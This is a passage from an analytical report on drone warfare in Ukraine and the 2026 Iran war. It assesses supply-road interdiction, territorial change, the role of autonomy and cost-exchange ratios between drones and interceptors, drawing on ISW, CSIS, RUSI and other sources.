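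It is also unclear which weapon to credit for the loss of a particular vehicle. A mine may stop a tank, the crew may run, and an FPV may burn the tank an hour later. Jajcay's team mostly struck targets that another weapon had already hit, so FPVs look much more important if analysts credit the last weapon to hit a vehicle rather than the one that stopped it.

Neither kind of count includes vehicles that stay away because of drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) describes a "kill zone" reaching 15 to 25 kilometres from the front, where drones endanger anyone who moves. Neither army can gather enough troops or armour within 30 kilometres of the front for a large breakthrough. Drones therefore affect the campaign even when they hit nothing, so their share of casualties can't show how the front would have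 moved without them.

### Russia's campaign against supply roads in 2025

An air force would normally cut an enemy's supply roads by bombing them. Neither side could do this in Ukraine, because air defences kept crewed aircraft away from the battlefield. ISW's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) describes how Russia used small drones as a partial substitute. The drones couldn't carry enough explosive to destroy a bridge or a highway, so Russian crews attacked the vehicles on the roads.

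Longer drone range made this possible. Some Ukrainian sources told ISW that the kill zone was between 500 metres and 2 kilometres deep in 2024, and others put it at 10 kilometres or more by the summer of 2025. Russian cable drones could strike about 7 kilometres behind the front in early spring and about 20 in summer. Russia's Molniya drone could fly up to 50 kilometres, and crews used other drones to relay its signal.

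On 16 July 2025 Ukraine closed stretches of the T0514 highway to civilians. The highway runs 25 to 54 kilometres behind the front and helps supply the fortified towns that anchor Ukraine's defence of Donetsk region. A soldier reported that Russian drones hit two or three vehicles a day on one of the last two supply roads to Pokrovsk. Near Dobropillia, troops walked up to 14 kilometres to deliver supplies. Units stayed at the front for long periods because their replacements couldn't reach them safely.

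Russia then advanced around Lyman, Siversk, Kostiantynivka, Pokrovsk and Novopavlivka, and ISW judges that the drone attacks probably helped. That is plausible because soldiers short of food, ammunition and rest are less able to hold a line. But Russia used its cable drones most in the sectors it had prioritized, and presumably sent more infantry there too, so nobody can say how much the drones contributed.

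The advance was also slow. Russian forces took an average of 13.2 square kilometres a day in 2025, or about 4,800 over the year, which is less than 1 percent of Ukraine. That was roughly a sixth more than ISW's 2024 total of about 4,170. Pokrovsk fell only after a 22-month campaign, and the advance did not speed up afterwards. ISW calls this a slow form of manoeuvre that still relied on attacks on foot.

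This is probably the clearest case in the war of drones helping an army advance against a comparable opponent, but it owed very little to autonomy. Pilots steered nearly all of the drones over cables or radio links. ISW describes one exception, the Chernika-2, which found its way to a set point under jamming by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain.

The Russian advantage faded within a year. From August 2025 Ukraine hunted the operators of Rubikon, the elite Russian drone unit that had developed the method. Rubikon was also expanding quickly, and ISW thinks the quality of its recruits and training probably fell. By early 2026 Rubikon was much less effective.

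### Ukraine's campaign at longer range in 2026

Ukraine first attacked Russian air defences. ISW found visual evidence of at least 107 strikes on Russian air-defence systems and radars between November 2025 and late May 2026. As these defences thinned, Ukraine could send more and larger drones deeper into occupied territory.

By 29 January 2026 Ukrainian troops had also begun a counterattack in the south. According to CFR, Ukraine retook 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres) in five days of February. A Russian blogger claimed that Ukraine had flown 300 to 400 drones at once over a small sector. In March armoured vehicles drove 19 kilometres behind positions where ISW had previously observed Russian troops. ISW considers that this would have been impossible under the conditions of 2025.

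The attacks on roads came later. In May Ukrainian drones hit fuel tankers and military lorries more than 100 kilometres behind the front, and Russian officials and bloggers reported attacks more than 160 kilometres behind it, on the highway between Russia and Crimea. The Russian-appointed governor of occupied Kherson region restricted civilian lorries on the route. On 31 May a Ukrainian army corps reported that its drones could control movement around Luhansk City and four other towns, 50 to 90 kilometres behind the front, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 31, 2026* (2026).

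ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 1, 2026* (2026) counts at least 210 mid-range strikes in May and 303 in June. By the end of June, a Ukrainian spokesman said Russian units near Kharkiv and Sumy were rationing generator fuel and carrying supplies forward on foot during assaults. Ukrainian soldiers had described much the same conditions near Dobropillia a year earlier.

ISW's maps show how the front responded.

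| Period | Change in Russian-held ground (km²) | Per day (km²) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for 2025 | about +4,800 | +13.2 | ISW |
| June 2025 | +481 | +16.0 | ISW |
| November 2025 | about +600 | about +20 | Novaya Gazeta Europe |
| January–April 2026 | about +350 | +2.9 | ISW |
| April 2026 alone | −116 | −3.9 | Novaya Gazeta Europe |
| June 2026, including infiltrated ground | +30 | +1.0 | ISW |
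| October 2026 | −27 | −0.9 | Critical Threats |
| November 2026 | just under +20 | +0.7 | Saillofest |

All the figures come from ISW, some of them as reported in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *ISW* (2026), Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026) and Saillofest's *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an* (2026). The rows do not all measure exactly the same thing, because in early 2025 ISW did not distinguish between ground Russian troops controlled and ground they had only slipped into. The difference between the years is far too large for this to explain. Comparing the same months of each year also removes most of the effect of the weather.

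Saillofest estimates that Russia lost a net total of about 300 square kilometres from March to November 2026, half of what it took in November 2025 alone. Ukraine therefore stopped the Russian advance but reversed little of it.

The change looks more dramatic in the Ukrainian General Staff's loss figures, which imply that Russia suffered 1,298 casualties per square kilometre gained in June 2026, 19 times the 68 in June 2025. But total Russian casualties rose by only a fifth, from 32,680 to 39,490, so nearly all of the difference comes from Russia gaining less ground. The ratio is meaningless in a month when Russia loses ground.

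The General Staff's count of destroyed vehicles is a poor measure of the mid-range campaign, because it presumably includes vehicles that short-range drones and artillery hit near the front. The General Staff reported 12,867 Russian fuel vehicles and fuel tanks destroyed in June 2026, 3.8 times as many as a year earlier. ISW could confirm only 303 mid-range strikes that month, though some strikes leave no public evidence.

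### How much of the change autonomy explains

Russian military bloggers credited Ukraine's success to the Hornet more often than to any other drone. The Hornet is an American-made one-way attack drone with a range of 150 kilometres. They attributed its effectiveness to its AI and its Starlink connection, which let it operate where Russia was jamming. A Bloomberg report of 12 June 2026 also presented AI as central to Ukraine's new edge. According to the Ukrainian site 24 Kanal, which summarised the report, the new drones could find and strike depots and command posts on their own.

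The timing is evidence against giving the Hornet most of the credit. Russia's monthly gains peaked in November 2025 and then fell for months. Russian officials said they first saw the Hornet in March 2026, and the attacks on the highways to Crimea began in May, more than three months after the southern counterattack started. The Hornet may help explain why Russia failed to recover in the summer, but it can't explain the winter slowdown. Machine guidance on FPVs had spread earlier and may have contributed, but no published evidence separates its effect from that of having more drones.

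ISW attributes Ukraine's success to several factors, emphasising better planning, strikes on air defences and the ability to concentrate drones in one place. Ukraine introduced army corps in early 2025, which gave it headquarters able to plan larger operations. In August 2025 the defence ministry required all units to use Delta, software that combines drone video, sensor data and reports into one shared map. A higher hit rate can be useless when units know of too few targets, and Delta addresses that shortage. Delta is probably the strongest rival to autonomous guidance as an explanation for Ukraine's success, since it helps piloted drones just as much.

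Starlink also gave Ukraine an advantage. SpaceX cut Russia's access in early February, days after the southern operation began, so ISW regards the cutoff as a strong boost rather than the main cause. The cutoff also forced Russian drone crews to use more conspicuous antennas, which Ukrainian drones could find and strike. Ukraine kept its own access, and the satellite link removes the need for autonomy over most of a mid-range drone's flight.

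Destroying radars and missile launchers helps every drone, whether a person or software steers it. The number of drones also matters. A Ukrainian presidential official said in April that Ukraine had 1.3 strike drones at the front for each Russian one. The drone maker Trypillian told Kryzhanivska that the government contracted about five times as many mid-range drones in the first months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

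This can be roughly compared with the gain from guidance. Jajcay's log suggested that guidance would have given his crew 1.6 to 1.9 times as many hits. If all 303 strikes in June used guidance, and it helped by the same factor, the same drones would have made roughly 160 to 190 strikes without it, somewhat fewer than in May. That would have been a serious loss, setting the campaign back by about a month of growth, but orders for drones rose fivefold. The calculation is crude because Jajcay's drones flew much shorter distances and orders may not match deliveries. Guidance might have added more if satellite links often fail near defended targets.

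Manpower is harder to treat as a separate cause, because if drones cause most of the casualties, Russia's shortage of soldiers is partly a result of the drone campaign. Since December 2025 Russia has reportedly lost more soldiers each month than it has recruited. A Ukrainian government project estimated that Russia recruited about 940 contract soldiers a day in early 2026, when it needed at least 1,100 to meet its annual target. Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2026) reports that ISW also blames the Kremlin's restrictions on Telegram, which Russian units used to coordinate.

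The evidence suggests that autonomy helped Ukraine's campaign but was not among the largest causes of its results. That estimate could change if Ukraine published what share of successful mid-range strikes happened after the link had failed, because a drone without guidance would probably have missed in those cases.

### The six-month forecast

In the same Bloomberg report, George Barros of ISW predicted that Russia would find a way to neutralise Ukraine's advantage within about six months, or by about mid-December 2026. InternetUA, another Ukrainian site that relayed the report, describes Russian forces already trying to do so by dispersing their depots, protecting supply routes and bringing in more air defences. One Russian blogger, however, thought Russia was unlikely to adapt to the Hornet within the next six to twelve months.

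The evidence up to early December fits the blogger's view better. Ukrainian drones hit Russian supply lorries 770 times in September, up from 630 in August and the highest monthly figure of the year (Axe, 2026, *Supplying Crimea is turning into a nightmare*). By then, Russian lorries were travelling in convoys with their own air defence. Russia lost ground in September and October. It gained a little in November, but less than the uncertainty in the map.

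More than a third of the 196 square kilometres that Russia captured or consolidated in November was ground its troops had already infiltrated. Excluding that ground would turn the month's small net gain into a net loss of about 50 square kilometres. Differences in how such ground is counted may explain why *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026), a weekly newsletter that follows Ukrainian military data, recorded a sixth net Russian loss in a row in the last week of November. Jomini of the West considers it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has run out of strength, but also reports evidence to the contrary. Ukraine took no ground that week, Russia gained 14 square kilometres north and north-east of Kharkiv, and the ground was beginning to freeze, which makes it easier for vehicles to move.

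Russia has also been building its own long-range campaign. Kryzhanivska reports that it has concentrated on creating a kill zone about 40 kilometres deep around Sloviansk. *Russia fired nearly 8,000 Molniya and Lancet drones at Ukraine’s front* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Ukraine's General Staff counted that many in one week, including more than 1,600 Molniyas on 30 October alone. The General Staff said Ukrainian forces had stopped nine in ten of the week's drones. If so, about 800 got through, far more than the 303 strikes ISW could document for Ukraine's mid-range campaign in all of June, though the Russian figure includes attacks much closer to the front.

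Barros may therefore be only slightly early. The Ukrainian advantage has lasted at least seven months if it began with the road attacks in May, and longer if it began with the winter counterattack. That is similar to the year or so each army has usually needed to match a new weapon on a large scale.

### Infiltration and glide bombs

Russian ground forces have responded to drones mainly by sending fewer men at a time. Groups of one to three soldiers move through tree lines, cellars and other cover, slip between thinly manned Ukrainian positions, and meet at an agreed point behind them. Once enough have arrived, usually about a squad, they attack a strongpoint. A drone crew can kill any of these men but has to find each one first, and guidance software works poorly against single soldiers among trees.

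Russian troops can infiltrate an area without controlling it. They first entered Kostiantynivka in October 2025. By the end of June 2026 they had advanced or infiltrated into 37 percent of the city, and three quarters of Russia's gains that month were in the area around it. In July Moscow claimed to have captured the city. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reports that Russian forces were still assaulting the sector daily in November without any significant gain, and that Ukraine's General Staff counted 68,104 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded along the whole front that month. The count is one side's claim, but it suggests that the Russian army has suffered heavy losses despite using infiltration.

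Ukrainian attacks on lorries and depots do little to stop Russian glide bombs, because the aircraft that drop them fly from bases behind the zone in which Ukraine is hunting vehicles. Glide bombs are ordinary aircraft bombs with wings and a guidance kit, and Russian aircraft can release them from far enough away to avoid most Ukrainian air defences. A typical one weighs 500 kilograms, whereas Trypillian's mid-range drone carries a 2.5-kilogram warhead. On 1 July 2026 a Ukrainian brigade near Pokrovsk reported that Russia had intensified its glide-bomb, artillery and drone strikes, though the brigade was still counterattacking.

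No published figure separates the effect of glide bombs on the 2026 front from that of other weapons. Ukraine evidently wants the same capability, since in May its defence minister announced the country's first domestically made guided glide bomb, which has a 250-kilogram payload. A drone campaign can stop an army's supplies but still be unable to break up a concrete position.

### Positions that robots held or took

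Ground robots have fought as well as carried supplies. Ukraine's Third Army Corps has said that one of its tracked robots, armed with a heavy machine gun, defended a position for 45 days in 2025, returning regularly for ammunition and maintenance. The robot took the place of soldiers in the trench, but its remote operators still decided when to shoot.

People also steered the robots in the all-robot attack near Lyptsi. Operators probably also steered the assault that Arab News called fully autonomous, since a Ukrainian brigade was still presenting AI navigation for a ground robot as a novelty in November 2026.

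These operations matter for an army that is short of infantry. If a robot takes the most dangerous post, the unit may lose a machine instead of two or three people. But each operation concerns a single position. The armoured advance in March, which went 19 kilometres behind former Russian positions, was a much larger operation, and ISW credits it to planning and local superiority in the air, with no mention of robots. The record mission count for October doesn't show whether robots have held more ground than soldiers would have.

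### Precise mass or combined arms

Horowitz and his co-authors interpret the Ukrainian campaign as a success for "precise mass", the combination of accuracy and large numbers that cheap sensors, commercial manufacturing and AI now make possible. Armies used to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones. The Hornet costs under $10,000 to make, so a commander can afford to lose many of them. CFR argues that such weapons were a key driver of Ukraine's recent gains, which it could not have achieved by matching Russia's conventional arms or manpower. In this account, AI is one of several reasons that costs have fallen, and also a backup for when a drone loses its link, as with the TFL-1.

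RUSI's researchers also give drones a large role, but treat them as part of a force that needs artillery, infantry and armour. Jajcay's experience with his FPV team supports this view. The attack on the Kerch road bridge, which links Russia with Crimea, is a more recent example. Hill (2026) reports in *Ukraine Update* that Ukraine spent weeks in autumn 2026 destroying radars, jammers and air defences, then sent drones and several types of missile against the bridge. A section collapsed on the second night. Three earlier attempts had caused only temporary damage.

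Both sides can accept nearly all the evidence from 2026. They disagree about what Ukraine would have done with the same money and people but fewer drones. If more shells, mines and armoured vehicles could have stopped the Russian advance just as well, drones were a useful addition to an ordinary defence. Those weapons seem unlikely to have replaced drones in attacks on roads, because neither army had another cheap way to hit moving lorries 100 kilometres behind the front. It is more plausible that they could have replaced drones in the last few kilometres, where artillery and mines can also stop an attack.

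The counterattacks support both readings. Drones had to suppress the Russian drone crews before armour could move, so they did more than supplement the armour. But drones alone did not occupy the ground, and the advance depended on troops and vehicles ready to exploit a temporary gap. Calcara and colleagues would probably recognise this pattern from Libya, where the same drones succeeded or failed depending on the jamming and air defences around them.

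Ukraine's gains were also limited. ISW judged in May that neither side could yet carry out a large-scale manoeuvre, and called Ukraine's opportunity temporary. In November, Jack Watling wrote in RUSI's *Ukraine Straddles Diverging Fronts* that Ukraine was gaining the advantage at the front, but that damage was accumulating in its rear and its funding remained uncertain. He expected the war to continue into a sixth year.

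## Cost-exchange ratios

Drones helped Ukraine stop the Russian advance in 2026, but Ukraine can fight this way only as long as it can pay for it. The usual economic argument for drones is that a $35,000 drone can make the enemy fire a $3 million missile. Those prices are about right, but judging the exchange also requires knowing how many drones never reach their targets, what the missile was protecting, and how many of each weapon the two sides can build. The price difference also doesn't show that autonomy made the drone cheap.

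### What the ratio compares

A cost-exchange ratio compares what one side spends on an attack with what the other side spends to stop it or loses to it. Suppose an attacker launches ten $35,000 drones, each at a different $5 million electricity transformer. The defender shoots down nine of them with $1 million missiles, and the tenth destroys its transformer.

The attacker spent $350,000 to destroy one target, and the defender spent $1 million per interception. The attack cost the defender $14 million, including the lost transformer, which is forty times what it cost the attacker. The defender was still right to fire, because $9 million of missiles saved $45 million of transformers. People who argue that drones have made defence unaffordable will cite the forty-to-one ratio and leave out the $45 million saved, which is the figure missile sellers will cite.

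CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* estimates what Russia pays per target struck with the Shahed drone, assuming a price of $35,000 each. Fewer than one in ten Shaheds reached a target in its data, which ran to December 2024, so each target struck cost Russia about $350,000. The best Russian missile by this measure, the Kh-22, cost around $1 million per target. The Shahed is nearly thirty times cheaper to buy than the Kh-22 but only about three times cheaper per target struck. Because it carries a twentieth of the explosive, it costs about $3,200 per pound of warhead delivered, compared with about $450 for the missile. The missile is therefore the better buy against anything that needs a large explosion.

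Even the price of a Shahed drone is uncertain. Estimates in the CSIS study range from $20,000 to $80,000. According to UNITED24 Media, leaked documents showed Russia paying over $370,000 apiece in 2022, before Russian mass production lowered the price. The Kyiv Independent notes that cost estimates also depend on whether one counts the original price or the replacement cost, and on how many drones in a raid are cheap decoys. The hit rate has risen from under 10 percent to nearly 20, according to CSIS's *Russia's Massed Strikes*. At $20,000 to $80,000 per drone and hit rates of 10 to 20 percent, each Shahed hit costs Russia $100,000 to $800,000.

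### Ukraine's long-range strikes

Ukraine attacks refineries, arms factories and depots deep inside Russia with its own one-way attack drones. RUSI's *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), citing Ukrainian officers, reports that Ukraine launches 100 to 150 drones at a well-defended target, at $20,000 to $80,000 each, and around ten get through. Each salvo therefore costs between $2 million and $12 million, or $200,000 to $1.2 million per arriving drone. At the midpoints of 125 drones and $50,000 each, the cost per arriving drone is $625,000.

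RUSI's researchers found that even when drones reach their targets, their small warheads often cause negligible damage, which Russia can quickly repair. To destroy a hardened target, Ukraine has often had to fire over 100 drones along one route to exhaust the air defences before sending cruise missiles or larger drones, so the cost of the hit includes both the first drones and the weapons that follow.

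Defended targets are harder to attack, and Russia has too many sites to protect them all, so Ukraine looks for undefended ones with fuel or delicate equipment, where a small explosion can start a large fire. Carnegie Endowment (2024) estimated that a raid on a refinery costs $1–5 million. The plant is worth billions, but a single drone hit does not destroy it.

Enemy countermeasures can also raise the cost per hit. GMLRS rockets, which Ukraine fires from American-made launchers at targets behind the front, hit close to 70 percent of the time in 2022 but often only about 8 percent in 2025, according to Ukrainian data given to RUSI. If the price of a rocket stayed the same, that drop raised the cost per hit almost ninefold.

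Whether the campaign has been worth the money depends on which losses one counts. *Precise mass in action* (Plichta, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of Ukraine's strikes between June 2022 and January 2025, found that they imposed severe costs on Russia even though air defences could shoot the drones down. *Melting the Steel and Black Gold*, by Frontelligence Insight and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, used more than a hundred satellite images to estimate that Russian energy sites suffered at least $658 million of physical damage from September 2024 to February 2025. That sum would pay for between 55 and 330 salvos of the size RUSI describes, or roughly two to thirteen a week. Physical damage alone could therefore have exceeded what Ukraine spent on drones, but not by much if most raids were large.

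Counting lost income makes the campaign look much better. UNITED24 Media relays a Moscow Times estimate from March 2026 that the strikes had cost the Russian oil industry over $12.3 billion, of which $1.2 billion was physical damage. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine claims in *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* that every dollar Ukraine spends on long-range strikes costs Russia about $10 in direct and indirect losses. If physical damage is also a tenth of those losses, Ukraine destroys about a dollar's worth of Russian property for each dollar it spends. The other nine dollars are mostly lost profits, which depend on oil prices and on how fast Russian companies can repair their refineries.

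The council has an interest in a high figure, and outsiders can't easily check it, because analysts disagree even about how much of the campaign is aimed at oil. Re: Russia, an analytical website, estimates that oil sites made up 75 to 80 percent of successful long-range strikes in 2025 and early 2026, while Meduza estimates about a third. Attributing a third of Ukraine's spending to oil strikes instead of three quarters would more than double the return for the same oil losses.

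The evidence on refineries in 2026 is similarly mixed. Aris (2026) describes the dispute in *How effective are Ukraine's drone strikes at destroying Russian refinery production?* Reuters reported in May that refineries with about a quarter of Russia's capacity had stopped or cut production. Experts told Forbes Russia that this overstated the loss, because most damaged plants keep working at a lower rate and workers can repair some in days. Meduza found that lost capacity peaked in late summer and early autumn 2025, after which operators learned to repair equipment quickly or switch to spare units.

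Later analyses have been more favourable to Ukraine. The Financial Times' *Ukraine striking Russian energy infrastructure at unprecedented rate* counted at least 194 hits on refineries since the start of 2026, eleven times as many as in the same period of 2025, and described Russia's worst fuel crisis in decades. But the campaign has become more expensive. Missile Matters' *Ukraine's Deep-Strike Drone Campaign Against Russian Oil Infrastructure* cites estimates, which it considers hard to confirm, that Ukraine launched over 7,000 long-range drones in March 2026. At RUSI's prices, those drones would have cost between $140 million and $560 million.

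Ukraine also gains from drones that Russia shoots down, because they use up interceptors. According to RUSI, Russia was firing interceptors faster than it made them in 2025, mainly those for its older and shorter-range systems. If Russia runs short, more drones in the next salvo will get through and each hit will cost Ukraine less.

### Drones and mortars at the front

At short range, Jajcay's team used about $500 of equipment per FPV sortie, and 43 percent of sorties hit, so each hit cost about $1,160. A mortar shell cost less than $100, so a mortar crew could fire at least eleven shells for the price of one FPV hit. Jajcay doesn't say how many shells it takes to hit a vehicle, but he thought a trained mortar crew was more reliable than the drones. He could not remember his team striking anything out of mortar range, and mortars could put shells on a target in under five minutes, compared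 with about 15 for his drones.

The real cost per hit was probably somewhat higher. If the team had thrown away the quarter of its drones that were too faulty to take off, each hit would have cost about $1,550, but crews repaired some and used others for spare parts. Fewer than one in ten missions did something no other weapon could, and counting only those, each success cost over $5,000 in drones.

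A November 2025 study by the Kyiv School of Economics cites a lower estimate from Ukraine's drone forces, an average of $850 to damage one target. That average covers several types of drone, presumably including the reusable ones that drop grenades and fly home, which Jajcay also found cheaper per attack. But Small Wars Journal's *Are Expensive Droned Numbered?* (2026) reports that 80 to 90 percent of the small drones flown in the war fail to complete their missions. If each drone cost $500, each completed mission would cost $2,500 to $5,000.

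A guidance module lowers a drone's cost per hit only if it raises the hit rate by a larger proportion than the price. The table uses the hit rates from the earlier calculation for Jajcay's team. The module prices are hypothetical, though $500 matches Jajcay's report that FPVs with night vision or a 10-kilometre cable cost about twice as much as the basic model.

| FPV drone | Cost per drone | Hits per 100 sorties | Cost per hit |
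|---|---|---|---|
| Radio control only | $500 | 43 | $1,160 |
| Machine guidance, $100 module | $600 | 68–80 | $750–880 |
| Machine guidance, $300 module | $800 | 68–80 | $1,000–1,180 |
| Machine guidance, $500 module | $1,000 | 68–80 | $1,250–1,470 |
| Optical cable, 10 km | $1,000 | 55–61 | $1,640–1,820 |

For a skilled crew, the module pays for itself if it costs less than about $290 to $430. A crew that hits 15 percent of the time without guidance and 60 percent with it could pay up to $1,500. The module's price matters much less on a larger drone. A $300 module adds 6 percent to the cost of a Hornet, which is around $5,000 according to Small Wars Journal.

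Units have bought cable drones in large numbers even though the cable looks expensive in this table. This is partly because crews can still attack with them when a jammer would keep a radio-controlled drone on the ground. The calculation misses this advantage because it counts only drones that took off. Commanders may also care more about destroying a particular vehicle today than about the average price of a hit.

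### The defender's bill

A PAC-3 interceptor for the American Patriot system costs over $3 million, at least 85 times as much as a $35,000 Shahed. CSIS also priced a cheaper missile, a version of the AIM-9X that Ukraine fires from its NASAMS launchers, at just over $1 million. It compared that price with the $350,000 that Russia pays per target struck and concluded that using the missile against a Shahed loses more than $600,000 in value. Using it against a cruise missile is good value.

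Ukraine, however, has not relied on such missiles to stop most Shaheds. Its crews use machine guns and anti-aircraft guns, or send false satellite signals that lead the drones off course. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* judges that Ukraine has kept a favourable cost ratio overall but has run down its stock of expensive Western interceptors.

Interceptor drones made the defence cheaper still in 2025 and 2026. The Kyiv School of Economics found that they cost several times less than the reconnaissance drones they hunt. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and one in three hits, the defender spends $9,000 for each Shahed destroyed, about a quarter of what the attacker paid. This reverses the ratio, which would still favour the defender if only one interceptor in ten hit.

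RUSI's researchers explain that interceptor drones lack the acceleration, altitude and explosive power to stop a ballistic missile, and that one interceptor capable of doing so can cost as much as a hundred Shaheds. Russia's jet-powered attack drones have already complicated the defence, and Kryzhanivska writes that the countermeasures Ukraine is exploring vary widely in cost and effectiveness. A defender therefore needs both cheap and expensive weapons and has to avoid wasting the expensive ones. According to RUSI, Russian crews fired far more interceptors than necessary at American ATACMS missiles when these first arrived, but later learned to match the interceptor to the threat.

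### Interceptors and Reapers in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. By 4 March Iran had launched 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones at American forces and Gulf states. CSIS's *$3.7 Billion* estimates that the United States spent $1.7 billion on interceptors in the first 100 hours, with a possible range of $1.2 billion to $3.7 billion.

Iran's drones cost between $20,000 and $50,000 each, according to WHMI, an American radio station, so 2,000 of them cost $40 million to $100 million. The American bill was 17 to 42 times that, but the ratio for drones alone is unknown. Much of the American money went on stopping ballistic missiles, which only the most expensive interceptors can do, whereas CSIS lists guns and laser-guided rockets among the many cheaper weapons that work against a slow drone. The Gulf states also did much of the shooting, and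 reported intercepting some 1,300 drones by 3 March.

*The American Military's Center of Gravity*, by the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, gives totals of $5.79 billion in US spending on defensive munitions and $1.79 billion on offensive ones, a ratio of about three to one. It wrongly states that the United States spent $27.45 on defensive munitions for every dollar on offensive ones. That figure compares the average price of one interceptor with that of one offensive weapon. Neither figure is a cost-exchange ratio, because both cover only American spending and leave out what Iran paid.

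The totals are also uncertain. POGO's middle estimate for all munitions is $7.58 billion over roughly the first 34 days. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* puts the munitions bill at $26.1 billion, out of about $40 billion for the whole war up to the ceasefire and the skirmishes that followed. The difference is partly due to prices. POGO's figures imply $1.3 million for a Tomahawk cruise missile, while CSIS used $3.6 million in March and $2.6 million in its later report. Hvylya, a Ukrainian site, summarised an analysis that put the coalition's munitions at $26 billion in the first 16 days alone and called the result "a strategically ruinous cost-exchange ratio".

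The United States also lost many of its Reapers, large drones that crews fly by satellite link to watch and attack targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026) reported in mid-August that the country had lost at least 45 in the war with Iran, at $30 million to $50 million each. Ynet's *25% of US Reaper drone fleet lost in war with Iran* (2026) gives a pre-war fleet of about 185. In June, the Washington Times (2026) had also reported 45 losses, but that figure covered all Reapers lost in the Middle East since 2017, 28 in the Iran war and 17 to the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen.

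The estimated loss varies about threefold with the price assumed for a Reaper. At the $16 million used by Martinez (2026) in *More than a dozen $16M Reaper drones have been destroyed*, 45 Reapers would be worth $720 million, and at $50 million they would be worth $2.25 billion. Iran's spending on shooting them down is not public, so the cost-exchange ratio can't be calculated, though it was probably very favourable to Iran.

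General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, nevertheless called the Reaper "perhaps the most valuable player" of the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lost 45 Reaper drones during Iran war, equaling 25% of stockpile*. The losses don't necessarily contradict him. CSIS observes that the United States is much more willing to risk an uncrewed aircraft, so commanders presumably sent Reapers where they would not have sent a crew. But Ars Technica's *US seeks cheaper hunter-killer drones after Iran destroys $1B worth of Reapers* (2026) quotes a Pentagon notice that calls relying on aircraft costing more than $30 million "unsustainable" against layered defences. Ukraine had already learned this with the Bayraktar TB2, which had served Azerbaijan well. Small Wars Journal counts 26 lost, at $5 million each, and Ukraine had stopped flying them by the summer of 2022.

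### When a good ratio does not bring victory

Iran probably forced its enemies to spend several times what it spent, but its attacks fell by 80 to 90 percent after about the first five days, and CSIS found little evidence that they materially restricted American operations. Once the coalition had suppressed Iran's air defences, its aircraft could fly overhead and drop ordinary bombs fitted with guidance kits, at $80,000 to $100,000 each. Each bomb delivers 1,000 pounds of explosive for less than a third of what Russia spends for each Shahed that hits its target. Control of the air lowered the cost of a hit more than any drone had, although the bomb's price excludes the aircraft, the crew and the expensive missiles used to suppress the air defences.

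Budgets matter because a rich country can afford a bad ratio. UNITED24 Media estimates that Russia spent about $465 million on the 288 missiles and 5,059 drones it fired at Ukraine in February 2026. A year at that rate would cost $5.6 billion, or between 2 and 3.5 percent of outside estimates of Russia's military budget. A country with ten times its enemy's budget could lose five dollars for every dollar the enemy spends and still have half its budget left when the enemy's ran out.

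Money cannot always buy replacements in time. POGO calculates that the most heavily used American interceptors take 42 to 64 months from contract to last delivery. The Pentagon asked for nearly twelve times as much money for Tomahawks in its 2027 budget as in 2026, but the delivery time remained 47 months. Russian factories were making around 100 Shaheds a day, according to the Kyiv Independent, while American factories were making 48 PAC-3 interceptors a month when CSIS studied the problem. By July 2026, American stocks had fallen to fewer than 1,000 Patriot interceptors and about 250 interceptors for THAAD, a longer-range system that stops ballistic missiles, according to CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. CSIS worries mainly that the United States would need these interceptors in a war with China. The Reaper has no active production line, according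 to The Washington Times.

The ratios rarely include the cost of crews. Jajcay's $500 leaves out his team's time and training, and an army may run out of skilled pilots before it runs out of drones. The mortar shell's price also leaves out its crew.

Finally, a defender will pay a great deal to protect some targets. CSIS estimates that about one in ten Iranian missiles and drones got through to American bases and did between $4 billion and $9.4 billion of damage. If the other nine had done as much each, they would have added $36 billion to $85 billion. CSIS assumes that American forces made about half of the interceptions, which would mean they prevented $18 billion to $42 billion of damage. POGO estimates that they spent $5.8 billion on interceptors. If interceptors made up the same share of CSIS's higher munitions total, the figure would be about $20 billion. The defence probably paid for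 itself even at that price, though this calculation overstates the damage prevented, since many of the extra hits would have landed on buildings already in ruins. It also leaves out the lives of the people in the barracks and dining halls that Iran aimed at, whom commanders would have tried to protect at any price. Letting more drones through probably would not have saved the United Arab Emirates money either. The Defence Horizon Journal's *Analysis Of Shahed Drones From Ukraine To The Middle East* reports that the country detected 941 Iranian drones and that 65 got through, hitting ports, airports, hotels and data centres.

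### How much autonomy contributes

Autonomy explains little of the cost ratio between a Shahed and a Patriot. The Shahed flies to a location set before launch, and it is cheap because it is slow and simple and Russia builds it in huge numbers. Its hit rate roughly doubled, which halved the cost per hit, but CSIS credits new tactics, such as overlapping flight paths, staggered waves and higher altitudes. Those tactics thus gave Russia at least as large a gain per drone as machine guidance would probably have given Jajcay's team.

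Software could help Ukraine's long-range drones more, but mainly with navigation, because targets such as refineries do not move. Better navigation would save drones that go astray but not those that Russian missiles shoot down, and RUSI's figure of ten arrivals per salvo does not show how many are lost each way. If better navigation raised arrivals from ten to fifteen, the cost per arrival would fall by a third. That would be useful, but adding drones to the salvo could also get five more to the target.

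People still fly interceptor drones, and nearly all the savings from them so far have come from replacing missiles with something far cheaper. If automation doubled the hit rate of the hypothetical $3,000 interceptor, it would save another $4,500 per Shahed, which is useful but tiny compared with the price of a Patriot. The Jerusalem Post reports that some of the Reapers were lost because their control links failed. Software that flew them home might have saved those, but autonomy would not have made the ones that air defences shot down harder to hit.

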